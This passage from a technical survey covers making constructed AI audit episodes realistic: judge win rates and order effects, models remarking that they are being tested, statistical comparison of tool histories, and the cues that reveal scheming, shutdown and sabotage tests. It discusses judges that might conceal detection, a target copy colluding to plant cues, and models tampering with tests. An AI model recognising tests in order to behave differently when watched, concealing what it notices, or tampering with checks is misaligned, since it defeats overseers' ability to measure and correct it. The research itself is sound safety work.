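| Real episode wins in both orders | 40 |
| Second episode wins in both orders | 40 |
| First episode wins in both orders | 5 |

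The constructed episode wins 15 + 5 = 20 times when it comes first and 15 + 40 = 55 times when it comes second. A developer who always put it second would report a win rate of 55%, better than parity, while one who always put it first would report 20%. The balanced win rate is the average of the two, 37.5%. Choosing the order at random gives the same result on average, but with few pairs the constructed episodes can come second more often by chance.

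Balancing removes only part of the problem. In 45 of the 100 pairs, the verdict depended only on the order, and each of those pairs counts as half a win. In the 55 pairs where the judge was consistent, the constructed episode won 15, or 27%. A judge who always chose the second episode would give a balanced win rate of exactly 50%, and the developer would conclude that the states were indistinguishable from real ones. Developers should report how many verdicts changed with the order along with the win rate.

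This order effect may explain part of the study's most puzzling result. Single ratings implied a win rate of 0% for both judges, but the balanced win rates were 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. A balanced win rate can't be lower than half the difference between the two orders, so the order effect accounts for at least 15 points, or a third, of Sonnet's win rate and at least 3.5 points, or half, of Opus's.

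The rest of the gap is harder to explain. A pair in theory gives the judge more information than a single transcript, yet these judges did worse with pairs. Menon leaves open which setting better reflects the awareness that matters. The target sees each state on its own, which favors single ratings, but it isn't asked to rate the state.

The study used only five constructed transcripts per scenario, so one unusual transcript can move the win rate by up to 20 points. Both judges were Anthropic models. The real transcripts were chats while the constructed ones showed an agent at work, so the judges could have told them apart by format. The order effect is still convincing because the judges saw the same two transcripts in both orders. It also appeared with Sonnet 4.5 as judge when Menon gave the auditor real deployment materials, as Kissane and colleagues had done. Sonnet 4.5 was also their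 main judge, so the same indecision may have affected their win rates.

Ahlqvist and colleagues balanced the order and found that win rates also depended on whether the conversation came before or after the system prompt and tool definitions, especially for Opus 4.7. The ranking of the construction methods stayed the same. When they swapped judges, so that GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judged those of GPT-5.5, the win rates changed, but both of their methods still beat ordinary Petri. Win rates are therefore more trustworthy for comparing construction methods under a fixed procedure than as an absolute measure of realism.

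### Remarks about being tested

Developers can also check whether the target wrote during the episode, in its reasoning or in a message, that the scenario looks like a test. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness. Nobody asks the target, so a leading question can't prompt the remark, and the remark shows roughly when the suspicion arose.

Another model usually searches the transcripts for such remarks. It must distinguish suspicion about the situation from a response to facts stated in it. In their instructions, Kissane and colleagues give the example of a model that considers scoring lower after reading that systems scoring above 50% won't be deployed. This doesn't count as suspicion, because the model is responding to stated conditions and has not recognised the scenario as artificial.

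The choice of search model matters a lot. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, one researcher rated 65 transcripts that at least one model had flagged. Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the researcher's ratings when it scored only awareness. When it scored about forty qualities at once, the correlation fell to 0.76 and its scores were about a point too low on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.4's correlations were only 0.25 and 0.16, respectively. Because people checked only flagged transcripts, the number of remarks that every model missed is unknown. Souly and colleagues also had people review only flagged transcripts.

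A model's remark that it may be in a test is good evidence of suspicion, but the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it suspects nothing. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned testing in ordinary Petri audits, yet as a judge it identified those audits in 99% of pairs. Some of its reasoning was also missing from the transcripts, so it may have mentioned testing there.

How often models mention tests also depends on how their developers trained them. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Sonnet 4.5's training, and other work in which models without a reasoning stage mentioned tests less than 1% of the time. If a new model mentions tests less often than its predecessor did, the constructed states may be no more realistic than before.

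Models also make these remarks in real use. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the first messages of real harmful WildChat conversations, the models mentioned a test about 1% of the time. The target for a constructed state should therefore be the rate in comparable real episodes, which may not be zero.

Pushing the rate of remarks about being tested towards zero can also hide the problem. Kissane and colleagues at one point told the auditor to roll back whenever the target mentioned a test and to rewrite the message before it. They gave up this approach, although it reduced the remarks in the final versions of the conversations. Such a procedure keeps whichever version produces no remark, even if the target is suspicious and doesn't say so. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, repeated revision cut Opus 4.7's average score for such remarks from 19% of the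 maximum to under 1%, but the model could still pick out the audits in 89% of pairs.

### When a judge hides what it notices

All these measures assume that the model answers honestly. *EvalDetectBench* points out that neither it nor earlier work has tested this assumption. In a comment on Pimpale and colleagues' report, Evan Murphy argued that a model that can recognise tests could deliberately do badly when researchers measure that ability.

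A low win rate is good evidence of a detectable difference whatever the judge's motives, because a judge can't keep finding the constructed episodes by accident. A win rate near 50% is evidence of realism only if the judge is both capable and honest. Suppose an honest judge would pick out the constructed migration in 90% of pairs, for a win rate of 10%. If it answered at random instead, the win rate would be 50%, the same as if the states were perfect. If it always gave the opposite of its true opinion, the win rate would be 90%, which would look suspicious.

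A developer can test the judge on states with known flaws, such as a log entry with a future date or a row count that contradicts the table size. If the judge misses flaws that weaker models catch, something is wrong. So far, newer models have generally been better at recognising tests, so a new model that did worse than its predecessor would also be worth investigating. Neither check would expose a judge that reported obvious flaws but left out subtle ones it had noticed.

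A classifier trained on the same episodes gives a result that does not depend on a judge's cooperation. If the classifier easily separates constructed episodes from real ones while the judge's win rate is near 50%, the judge has either missed the difference or concealed it. Lack of skill is a common explanation. For example, the small Gemini model that judged Meshi and colleagues' shopping conversations did far worse before fine-tuning, and nobody has suggested that it was concealing what it could detect.

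The risk grows when the judge helps to build the states. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' revision method, the critic is a copy of the target, so it could steer the auditor towards a detail that only the target would detect and could later use to recognise its tests. The researchers saw no sign of this but did not investigate further because they expect such collusion to be discoverable with current and near-future models. A developer can reduce the risk by using a different company's model as the critic. The risk also applies to training, since a target that helps to choose its own training states could leave itself a cue that distinguishes them from deployment.

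## Comparing tool outputs and histories statistically

A judge or a trained classifier gives one verdict on a whole episode. A developer can also count specific things in the history, such as how often the agent calls each tool, and compare the counts with those from real sessions. These counts don't depend on a judge's honesty, and each difference between them points to something the developer can fix.

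### What to measure

| Feature | Measurement | Possible flaw in a constructed migration |
|---|---|---|
| Tool frequencies | Share of calls that go to each tool | The agent deletes files far too often |
| Number of calls | Distribution of calls per session | Every history has exactly forty calls |
| Order of calls | How often one tool follows another | The agent never rereads a file after editing it |
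| Output length | Characters per result, for each tool | Every log fits on one screen |
| Errors and timeouts | Share of calls that fail or run out of time | Nothing goes wrong except the backup |
| Time gaps | Time between calls, and between turns | A backup of many gigabytes takes one second |
| Repeated attempts | What the agent does after a failed call | The first retry always works |
| Unfinished side tasks | Background commands and delegated tasks without a result | Nothing else is running when the backup starts |
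| Agreement with earlier changes | Share of results that contradict earlier actions | A script lacks the edit the agent just made |

The mean is a poor summary of most of these features. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released data on 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. The sessions had 101 tool calls on average, but the median was 25 and one session in a hundred had more than 1,400. Constructed histories that all had 101 calls would match the mean but would be much longer than a typical session. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of prompts and tool results but kept character counts and timestamps, so their data can serve as a reference for lengths, time gaps and frequencies but not for content.

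Tool frequencies depend on the product. Three tools account for over 80% of Claude Code's calls in that dataset and 95% of Codex's. In Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat sessions, more than 45% of calls are shell commands. Of the 28 million calls in *AgentLogs*, 39.9% are file operations and 37.4% are shell commands. The scaffold can also change whether a model calls tools at all. Gurram (2026) reports in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* that Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of episodes when it had to write its calls as ordinary text, and in 93.5% when it used its built-in function-calling format. A developer should therefore compare constructed histories only with real sessions from the same scaffold.

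*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 agents, separates time gaps within a turn from those before a new turn, when the agent is waiting for a person. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the median wait for a person was 1.4 minutes and one in ten waits exceeded 20 minutes, while the median tool call took 0.3 seconds. Only 4% of tool calls took longer than a minute, but they made up 85% of all tool time. Backing up a large table belongs among these long calls. The target can detect a wrong duration only if the history shows it, for example in log timestamps.

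An error count depends on how errors are defined. *LiveClawBench* (2026) counts a call as failed if its result contains an error keyword, and notes that this misses semantic errors. It would miss the failed backup in the migration, for example, because the script reports success. The benchmark also measures how often an agent responds to an error by changing the arguments or switching tools, and how often it follows a write with a read or a test within three steps.

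Comparing each kind of error separately can reveal differences that a single error rate could hide. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared agents serving simulated and human users. Agents gave incomplete or incorrect outputs to simulated users 31.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% for different groups of human users. But the rate of wrong arguments with simulated users, 32.2%, was within the human range of 23.2% to 45.8%.

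Constructed histories can also lack the messiness of real sessions, such as interruptions and delegated work. Users in SWE-chat interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the agent delegated at least one task to another agent in 48% of the Claude Code sessions. A set of migrations with neither would be atypical.

### Checking results against earlier actions

A script can find many contradictions. It starts with a copy of the initial files and goes through the history call by call. When the agent edits a file, the script makes the same edit to its copy. When the agent reads a file, the script compares the recorded result with the copy.

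Shell commands complicate this because they can change any file, and most of those in SWE-chat are file or version-control operations. The script can run the commands in a sandbox or mark the affected files as unknown. People also edit files while the agent works. In 33.9% of SWE-chat sessions, both the agent and the user wrote some of the committed code, so a file the agent rereads may legitimately differ from what it wrote. The rate of apparent contradictions in constructed states should therefore be compared with the rate in real sessions, which won't be zero.

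If ordinary programs simulate the tools, the developer can replay the calls and compare the results with the stored ones. Gurram did this for simulated weather, medical and retail tools, and all 10,396 results matched except for dates in the forecasts. The calendar tool was not repeatable because concurrent sessions shared one calendar and could change it between calls. In 360 of 945 tasks in the same benchmark, the stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request, often because the generator had drawn random details for the request and then drawn them again for the solution. For example, the solution might look up a different product from the one the user asked about.

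Tools imitated by a language model are harder to keep consistent. *SynthTools* (2025) compared a model's imitation with programmed tools and found that 151 of 161 results matched. Most mismatches came from details such as whether a tool checks the user's login before or after it checks the arguments. At 94% accuracy per call, only about 8% of forty-call histories would contain no errors if errors were independent. Errors can also accumulate, because a wrong result may change the state that later results depend on. Williams and colleagues' tool simulator for replays has the same problem.

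*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how well a model can simulate an environment by giving it the current state and an action, then checking the new state and tool reply it predicts. Its 400 test cases come from 167 simulated environments and vary in whether the action succeeds and how much of the state it changes.

A simulated tool can be compared fairly with a real one only if both start from the same state. *MCP-Persona* (2026) infers from each real recording what state the tool must have been in and loads that state into the simulator. Otherwise, the simulator could fail merely because it had no record of a particular user. With this procedure, tools simulated in code scored about three times as high on text similarity to the real replies as a baseline that tended to return generic error messages.

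### SynAE's measurements

Wang and colleagues' SynAE measures validity by having a model judge or a fixed rule check whether each item's tool calls and answers carry out the request. On 100 tourist conversations, the default judge's agreement with human labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. SynAE also measures fidelity (how closely the data resemble the real data) and diversity (how much the items differ from one another).

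SynAE has three fidelity measures for tool calls. All are distances, so 0 is the best score even though their names contain the word "match". P stands for the synthetic data and Q for the real data.

tool-usage match = TV(P(tool), Q(tool))

call-count match = W₂(P(number of calls), Q(number of calls))

k-step planning match = Σ w(h) × TV(P(next tool | h), Q(next tool | h))

TV is the total variation distance, and W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two sets of numbers of equal size, W₂ is the root mean square of the differences after sorting both sets and pairing them in order. If three real sessions have 2, 2 and 8 calls and three constructed ones have 4 each, the means are equal but W₂ is √8, or about 2.8. In the planning measure, h is a sequence of k − 1 tools, and w(h) is how common that sequence is in the real data. The two-step version therefore measures what usually follows each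 tool, and the three-step version measures what usually follows each pair.

For text, SynAE turns each item into an embedding and computes nearest-neighbour precision and recall. Let r(x) be the distance from item x to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own dataset.

precision = share of synthetic items that lie within r(x) of some real item x

recall = share of real items that lie within r(y) of some synthetic item y

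Low precision means that many synthetic items resemble nothing real, and low recall that the synthetic set misses parts of the real one.

The main diversity measure, the Vendi score, is roughly the number of distinct items in the set. It starts from a table K of similarities between all m items and uses the eigenvalues λ of K/m:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The score is 1 if all the items are identical and m, the number of items, if no two have anything in common. SynAE treats a higher score as better because one of its purposes is to help developers widen test coverage. A developer who wants realistic states should aim for the diversity of the real data, since states that are more varied than the real data also fail to match it.

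### Equal frequencies, different order

Suppose real agents and constructed histories use four tools in these proportions:

| Tool | Real | Constructed | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Read | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Write | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| Delete | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

The differences add up to 40 percentage points, so the total variation distance is half of that, 0.20. The constructed agents delete four times as often as the real ones. Some of this difference may be intentional if the developer added dangerous deletions, so it helps to repeat the calculation on the history before the hazard.

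Small samples produce a distance even when they come from the same distribution. If a developer drew two independent samples of 100 calls from the real proportions above, the expected distance between them would be about 0.09. With 10,000 calls each, it would be about 0.009.

Frequencies alone say nothing about order. Suppose every real episode goes search, read, write, read, as the agent checks its own edit, while every constructed one goes search, read, read, write. Both sets have 25% searches, 50% reads and 25% writes, so the tool-usage distance is 0. The transitions differ:

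| Previous tool | Next step in real episodes | Next step in constructed episodes | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Read | Read | 0 | 0.25 |
| Read | Write 50%, end 50% | Read 50%, write 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Write | Read | End | 1 | 0.25 |

The two-step planning distance is 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The difference matters for safety training because agents in the constructed episodes never check their last edit.

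The end of the episode must be marked as a step here because otherwise nothing would follow the final write. *Can I Trust My Simulation Model?* (2023), which compares simulated and real records of business processes, also counts the first and last steps fully. Its n-gram distance adds up the differences in how often each short sequence occurs and divides by the total number of these short sequences in both logs. For the pairs above, with start and end markers, that gives 4/10, or 0.4. The paper's more exact measure matches each whole simulated sequence with a real one to minimize the total number of edits, but this becomes very slow for large logs.

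Comparing longer sequences of tool calls reveals more but requires more data. Zhu and colleagues observed 54 different tools in Claude Code, which can form 2,916 ordered pairs. A reference set of 25 sessions would contain few or no examples of most pairs, so differences in three-step sequences would mostly reflect chance.

### SynAE's degradation experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the measures by damaging data in known ways. Besides repeating a single conversation, as described earlier, they masked a share of the words in each conversation and had a language model fill the gaps. Another model then produced new tool calls and answers. These are some of the results for the tourist conversations:

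| Synthetic version | Tool-usage distance | Three-step planning distance | Precision of answers | Recall of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of words masked | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.640 | 0.933 |
| 90% of words masked | 0.041 | 0.135 | 0.240 | 0.693 |
| All words masked | 0.031 | 0.346 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| One conversation fills 10% | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
| One conversation fills 90% | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.882 | 0.489 |
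| One conversation fills 100% | 0.094 | 0.238 | 0.992 | 0.004 |

When the model invented every word, the tool frequencies still almost matched the originals, but the order of calls and the answers did not. When a single conversation filled the whole set, precision was nearly perfect and recall was almost zero. A developer who checked only tool frequencies in the first case, or only precision in the second, would have approved a very poor dataset.

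Comparing agents' success rates would not have exposed the invented conversations either. On those conversations, three small models' success rates differed from their rates on the original data by 3.3 points on average, less than the 5.2-point difference when only 10% of the words were masked. The models' ranking did change, but with only three models, a single swap is enough to change it.

A measure that works on one dataset may fail on another. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark with 200 items. Filling the set with copies of one conversation raised the tool-usage distance to 0.912 on BFCL but only 0.094 on the tourist data, probably because nearly all the tourist conversations use the same few tool sequences. The Vendi score, which measures diversity, is 2.9 for the tourist tool calls and 114 for BFCL. On BFCL, the distance also did not track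 how many words were masked. It was already 0.452 with 10% of the words masked and only 0.471 with 90%.

Simple text statistics were misleading too. When a model wrote new tourist conversations after seeing zero, one, three or five examples, its vocabulary overlap with the real data increased with the number of examples, from 0.39 to 0.68. But with a fixed set of examples, the mismatch in features such as length, city and type of attraction also increased, from 0.645 with one example to 0.875 with five.

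In a more realistic trial, Wang and colleagues used NVIDIA's NeMo software to generate conversations. One test agent succeeded on 96% of the original tasks, 64% of the synthetic tasks generated at a low randomness setting, and 30% of those generated at a higher setting. A developer with only the synthetic tasks would have greatly underestimated the agent's success on the originals.

The "real" data in all these experiments come from benchmarks, not production traffic. They are the tourist conversations, BFCL and a set of planning questions that contains no tool calls. SynAE also has no measure of time gaps, timeouts or agreement with earlier edits. The experiments show that the measures often respond to known damage, but not what score a constructed history needs before an agent would behave as it does in deployment.

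### Simulated logs and public traces

The closest example of a comparison with records of real systems comes from computer security. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the logs of a large technology company to test software that detects attacks. The logs record servers and employees rather than language-model agents, but the same statistics apply.

After calibration, the simulated mix of computing job outcomes was within a total variation distance of 0.036 of the mix in a public trace from Google's data centres. Canale had adjusted the simulator with public data, so this was partly a test of the adjustment. The simulated employees were much less realistic. Their activity had a Gini coefficient of 0.05, where 0 means that everyone is equally active, while the reference datasets ranged from 0.25 to 0.70. A setting that made the employees more varied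 raised the coefficient to 0.39. Constructed agent histories could easily be too uniform as well, given how much real sessions vary in length.

The result for another feature, the number of machines each person used per day, depended on the reference dataset. Its distribution was almost identical to that in the CERT dataset, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, from 0 to 1) of 0.001. Against login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the distance was 0.918. CERT is itself a simulation, so the close match was between two simulators. The laboratory's records are real, but they include automated accounts, which exaggerates the difference.

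The best detection software found 71% of the simulated attacks within a limit of ten false alarms a day. In the laboratory's records, only one version raised a useful alert within that limit. Canale attributes this mainly to the laboratory having a single type of log and no tables linking people to devices. Even a close match in the mix of job endings could not have predicted that result.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

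A developer may want one test that covers many features at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of episodes through a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two episodes are. The kernel usually works on embeddings. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) gives the standard formula:

MMD² = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2E[k(A, B)]

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares constructed and real episodes using the average similarity between randomly drawn pairs, as measured by a kernel. If the average is 0.8 for two constructed episodes, 0.5 for two real ones and 0.4 for one of each, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

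For a plain list of tool calls, the kernel can be 1 if two calls use the same tool and 0 if they don't. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences in tool frequency. In the four-tool example, it is 0.20² + 0² + 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.065. This number is hard to interpret on its own, so the developer runs a permutation test, shuffling the labels in the same way as for classifiers. If fewer than 5% of 1,000 shuffles give an MMD² at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

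In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this test to check whether a company that sells access to a model is really running that model. In each of 20 situations, they offered each model several tools that did the same job and recorded 50 choices. They shuffled labels only within a situation, so that differences between situations could not affect the result. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when it compared each of the 36 models with itself.

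Tool choices are therefore another part of model style that can separate constructed histories from real ones. When a provider added its own system prompt, *AgentProv* wrongly reported a different model in only 7% of cases, compared with 67% for a text-based test. This stability helps identify models, but it also means that a realism test based on tool choices could overlook an obviously artificial system prompt.

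For full episodes, the MMD result depends on the embedding, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes for data in general. If the embedding does not preserve a contradictory row count, MMD will not detect it.

### Many measurements, few users

Testing features separately increases the risk of false alarms. If a developer tests 20 independent features at the 5% level and none of them really differs, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Holm correction reduces this to 5% or less. The developer sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies this correction when it compares models' safety scores under different scaffolds.

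Calls from the same user aren't independent, just as sessions from the same repository aren't. The 432,510 calls in Zhu and colleagues' data come from only 43 developers. Codex accounts for 37% of the sessions but 67% of the calls, so a pooled tool frequency mostly describes Codex. Calculating the frequencies within each session and then averaging them gives every session equal weight. Resampling and label shuffling should also keep each user's sessions together, as with classifiers.

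Unusual periods can distort a reference set in the same way. From 24 November to 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in *AgentLogs* were code review requests, which are rare in the rest of the dataset. GitHub probably recorded these requests as agent sessions for only a short time. A reference set drawn from those two weeks would make ordinary coding sessions look unrealistic.

### Equivalence tests

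As with classifiers, failing to detect a difference does not prove a match. With a large enough sample, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. An equivalence test instead checks whether the difference is smaller than a stated margin.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below the negative margin and one to rule out a difference above the positive margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) explains that researchers should fix the margin in advance, based on how they intend to use the result. If they choose it after seeing the data, they can always find one wide enough to pass.

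A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a margin of 2 percentage points, chosen as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. One scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, changed the overall safety score by a statistically significant amount that was smaller than this margin. On individual benchmarks, only 4 of 12 comparisons between scaffolds fell within the margin.

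Gurram used an equivalence test to compare simulated tools with real ones. Four OpenAI models each attempted the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with a real web search, Python environment, calculator and file reader. The outcome measured was fabrication, defined as a confident answer given without any successful tool call. Gurram set the equivalence margin at 10 percentage points in advance.

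The models fabricated answers in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The difference of −2.2 points (90% interval −5.3 to 0.6) passed the equivalence test. However, this pooled result does not hold for every model. GPT-4.1 failed when tested alone, with a difference of −8.8 points (interval −15.7 to −2.1).

The margin was also generous for an outcome that occurred in only about one run in eight. The pooled result would have failed at a margin of 5 points. But the simulator probably caused few of the differences. In 23 of the 33 pairs of runs with different outcomes, the model's behaviour diverged before any tool had run, when it decided whether to call one. Gurram does not treat the pilot as proof that the simulated tools in the main experiments were realistic, since the pilot used different tasks and tools.

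Narrow margins require many episodes. Suppose an agent drops the table in 4% of failed-backup states, both real and constructed, and the developer wants to show that the two rates differ by less than 1 percentage point. Even if the observed rates were equal, the developer would need about 2,100 states of each kind for the 90% interval to fit inside that margin, which is far more real failed backups than most developers will collect.

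## Which parts of an episode give it away

A low win rate shows that a judge can recognise constructed episodes, but not which part the developer should fix. The judge's explanations are a starting point, though a judge may mention a flaw that had no effect on its verdict. Changing only one part of the episode and measuring the win rate again gives better evidence.

Testing fixes one at a time can mislead if an episode has several tells. Suppose a judge notices the tidy logs in 90% of constructed migrations and, independently, the oddly formal user in 90%. If either is enough to convince it that an episode is constructed, it recognises 99% of them. Realistic logs alone would only reduce that to 90%, and so would a realistic user. A developer who tried each fix separately might conclude that neither matters much, although together they would remove both tells.

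### Rewriting the surface of scheming tests

In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, Ivanov and Kadochnikov (2025) tried to disguise tests for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, written by the safety organisation Apollo Research. In a typical test, the system prompt gives the model a goal, and the model then learns from an internal memo that the company's managers want something else. It also learns that a monitoring system will shut it down if it disobeys the managers, and that it can edit the file that controls the monitoring.

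Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as a judge, estimated the probability that each scenario was a test. The researchers passed its reasoning to an editor, also Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rewrote the scenario to remove the suspicious features but kept the monitoring and the conflict between goals. The judge then scored the new version. Both the originals and the rewrites scored between 0.9 and 0.98. After three to five rounds, the scenarios barely worked as tests any more, but the judge still recognised them as tests. Real prompts for agents mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.35.

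The researchers then doubled the episodes' length twice by adding documents and irrelevant chatter, changed the user's goal a second time, softened the dilemma, and made the writing less formal, with occasional typos. Together, these edits lowered the scores only to between 0.80 and 0.90.

The judge's reasons suggest why. The last column applies Souly and colleagues' distinction between cues in the task and cues in the environment:

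| Feature the judge mentioned | Frequency | Type of cue |
|---|---|---|
| Later instructions contradict the system prompt | 97% | Task |
| Threats to the AI if it disobeys | 89% | Task |
| Monitoring tools, settings and suspicious technical details | 83% | Both |
| Embedded documents and emails that an AI would not usually see | 74% | Environment |
| An apparent test of whether the AI keeps to its original instructions | 69% | Task |
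| Resemblance to a jailbreak or an injected prompt | 54% | Task |
| Internal company messages with sensitive information | 49% | Environment |
| File paths that seem designed to test for leaks | 43% | Environment |
| An artificial ethical dilemma | 37% | Task |
| Everything needed for a perfect test is present | 31% | Both |

The two most common reasons for judging a scenario to be a test are the conflict and the threat that make it a test of scheming. In the discussion below the report, one of the researchers says that when they stopped asking the editor to preserve the conflict, the judge no longer identified the scenarios as tests. Those versions also no longer tested for scheming.

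The scores may understate how much the edits helped. A commenter who had done similar work found that recent Claude models tend to answer either 0.7 to 0.9 or 0.1 to 0.3, with little in between, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.83 could bring a scenario close to the point where the model's answer switches to the lower range. The same model was both editor and judge, which may also have made the rewrites easier to recognise.

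Surface features affect some detectors more than others. Devbunova trained a probe on a model's activations, and it mistook real users' messages for tests after another model had put them into a benchmark format. Neither that probe nor her improved one flagged the harmful requests in two safety benchmarks as tests, although harmful content strongly affects prompted judges. A probe and a judge can therefore react to quite different cues.

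### User messages and tidy stories

The Anthropic fellows who built a prompt generator for Petri tested the user's writing style separately from other features. They used a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and showed it many pairs of a short description and a matching real message from WildChat. The auditor could then describe a message and choose from the generator's drafts. Kissane and colleagues had tried giving the auditor a file of real messages for inspiration, but this barely made even the first message more realistic. An assistant model probably keeps much of its own style when it imitates examples.

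The fellows tested the generator on scenarios about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The generator was meant to make users more realistic, and the judge's complaints about unrealistic users fell from 21% to 7%. But whole episodes won no more often, and the judge still flagged harmful content and neat story arcs.

The fellows looked at cases where the judge mistook a real chat for the test, to find out which of these complaints were specific to constructed episodes. The judge still often mentioned harmful content in these cases, but rarely a neat story or an unnatural user. This suggests that harmful content makes this judge suspicious of any episode, real or constructed, while a neat story is mostly a flaw of constructed ones. A developer can make the story less neat without removing the hazard. In the migration, the developer could add a failed login,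 an unrelated question from the user and a script that turns out not to matter, so that the forty calls do not all lead to the failed backup.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also found little sign that simulated users matter much to the target. They never saw a target point out, unprompted, that its user was a model, so they dropped this cue from the instructions for the model that chose between the auditor's drafts.

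### System prompts, tools and codebases

Kissane and colleagues tested two versions of their library of deployment materials. The version with only real system prompts and tool definitions raised the win rate substantially. The full library, which also includes real codebases, raised it from 4.6% to 32.8%.

In one debugging scenario, when the judge correctly identified the audit, it cited an overly clean episode far less often with the library than without it, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure somewhat less often. But it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated project to keep track of. A real migration repository might have hundreds of files, any of which could contradict the next result the auditor invents.

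The library contained real bugs that closely matched the scenarios, such as one in the plotting software Matplotlib. When the code was less relevant, the win rate was only slightly lower, but the auditor ignored the library and invented a codebase more often.

The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the impossible tests, but this measurement may not have been sensitive enough to detect a moderate change. The auditor was instructed to try other wordings if the target behaved well by asking about the impossible test, and to stop once the target had tampered. A model that tampered on the first attempt would therefore count the same as one that tampered on the fourth.

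In the shutdown scenario, the library did not help until the researchers rewrote the task. In the original version, the agent has administrator rights and fetches simple coding problems one at a time. After a few problems, an alert announces that a new model will replace the agent and names the shutdown script, which the agent can edit. In the rewritten version, the agent makes real progress on a long research project before the alert appears at the end of an ordinary tool result. The rewrite accounted for most of the rise in the win rate from near 0% to 19.3%.

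The rewrite changed the task, its length and the position of the alert at once, so it is unclear which change helped. The alert's content stayed almost the same and may account for much of the remaining gap, since few real users see an agent warned that it will be replaced.

### Simulated files and internet services

An auditor that invents files as it goes can easily contradict itself. *improving petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes a way to plan the environment in advance. One model writes a short story about how an agent in a certain job might sabotage its work, and a second model reviews the story for realism. The first model then turns the story into a detailed blueprint that describes the files, system prompt, tools and user. The auditor follows this blueprint but still writes the exact contents during the audit.

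The researchers audited Gemini 3.1 Pro for sabotage in 16 scenarios, five times each with a blueprint and five times without. The model said it was in a test in three of the 80 audits without blueprints, each time because of something odd in the data or tool output, and in none of the 80 with blueprints. Three cases are too few to establish a difference. The blueprints also told the auditor not to nudge the target, so any difference may not be due to the files alone. The blueprints more clearly improved consistency, since without them the five repeats of a scenario were in effect five different audits on the same subject.

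Internet services are harder to imitate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) used Petri to simulate the circumstances of a July 2026 security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. In a majority of runs, most of the models tested raised the possibility that services such as GitHub were simulated. Every model except GPT-6 Astra said the services were real more often than it said they were simulated, and many transcripts contained both statements.

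A model's doubts about whether an episode is real can bias a test in either direction. If the model thinks GitHub is simulated, it may attack a project because it expects no harm to follow, and the test then overstates how badly it would behave in deployment. The test can also understate this, because a model that recognises a test of its alignment may hold back. Counting both cases as "evaluation awareness" would hide the direction of the bias.

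### Critique refinement and DISH

Ahlqvist and colleagues did not target a particular tell. They let copies of the target find the tells and had the auditor remove them, in a procedure called critique refinement. For each move, such as a user message or the output of the backup script, it works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts the move.
2. A copy of the target reads the conversation and the draft, and suggests how to make it look more like deployment.
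3. The auditor writes a revised draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like deployment.
5. The models repeat steps 2 to 4 once, starting from the winner.

The main version does this for four initial drafts in parallel, then compares the four winners in a knockout tournament. Each move therefore takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons, and an audit costs roughly 18 to 29 times as much as an ordinary one.

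The second technique, DISH, runs the target inside a real scaffold such as Claude Code, with the scaffold's system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders. The auditor still writes the user's messages and invents the tool results.

The table shows the realism win rates for both techniques. The first two columns of results cover 149 varied scenarios, and the last two cover 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased copy of each.

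| Target | Ordinary Petri, varied | Critique refinement, varied | Ordinary Petri, coding | DISH, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
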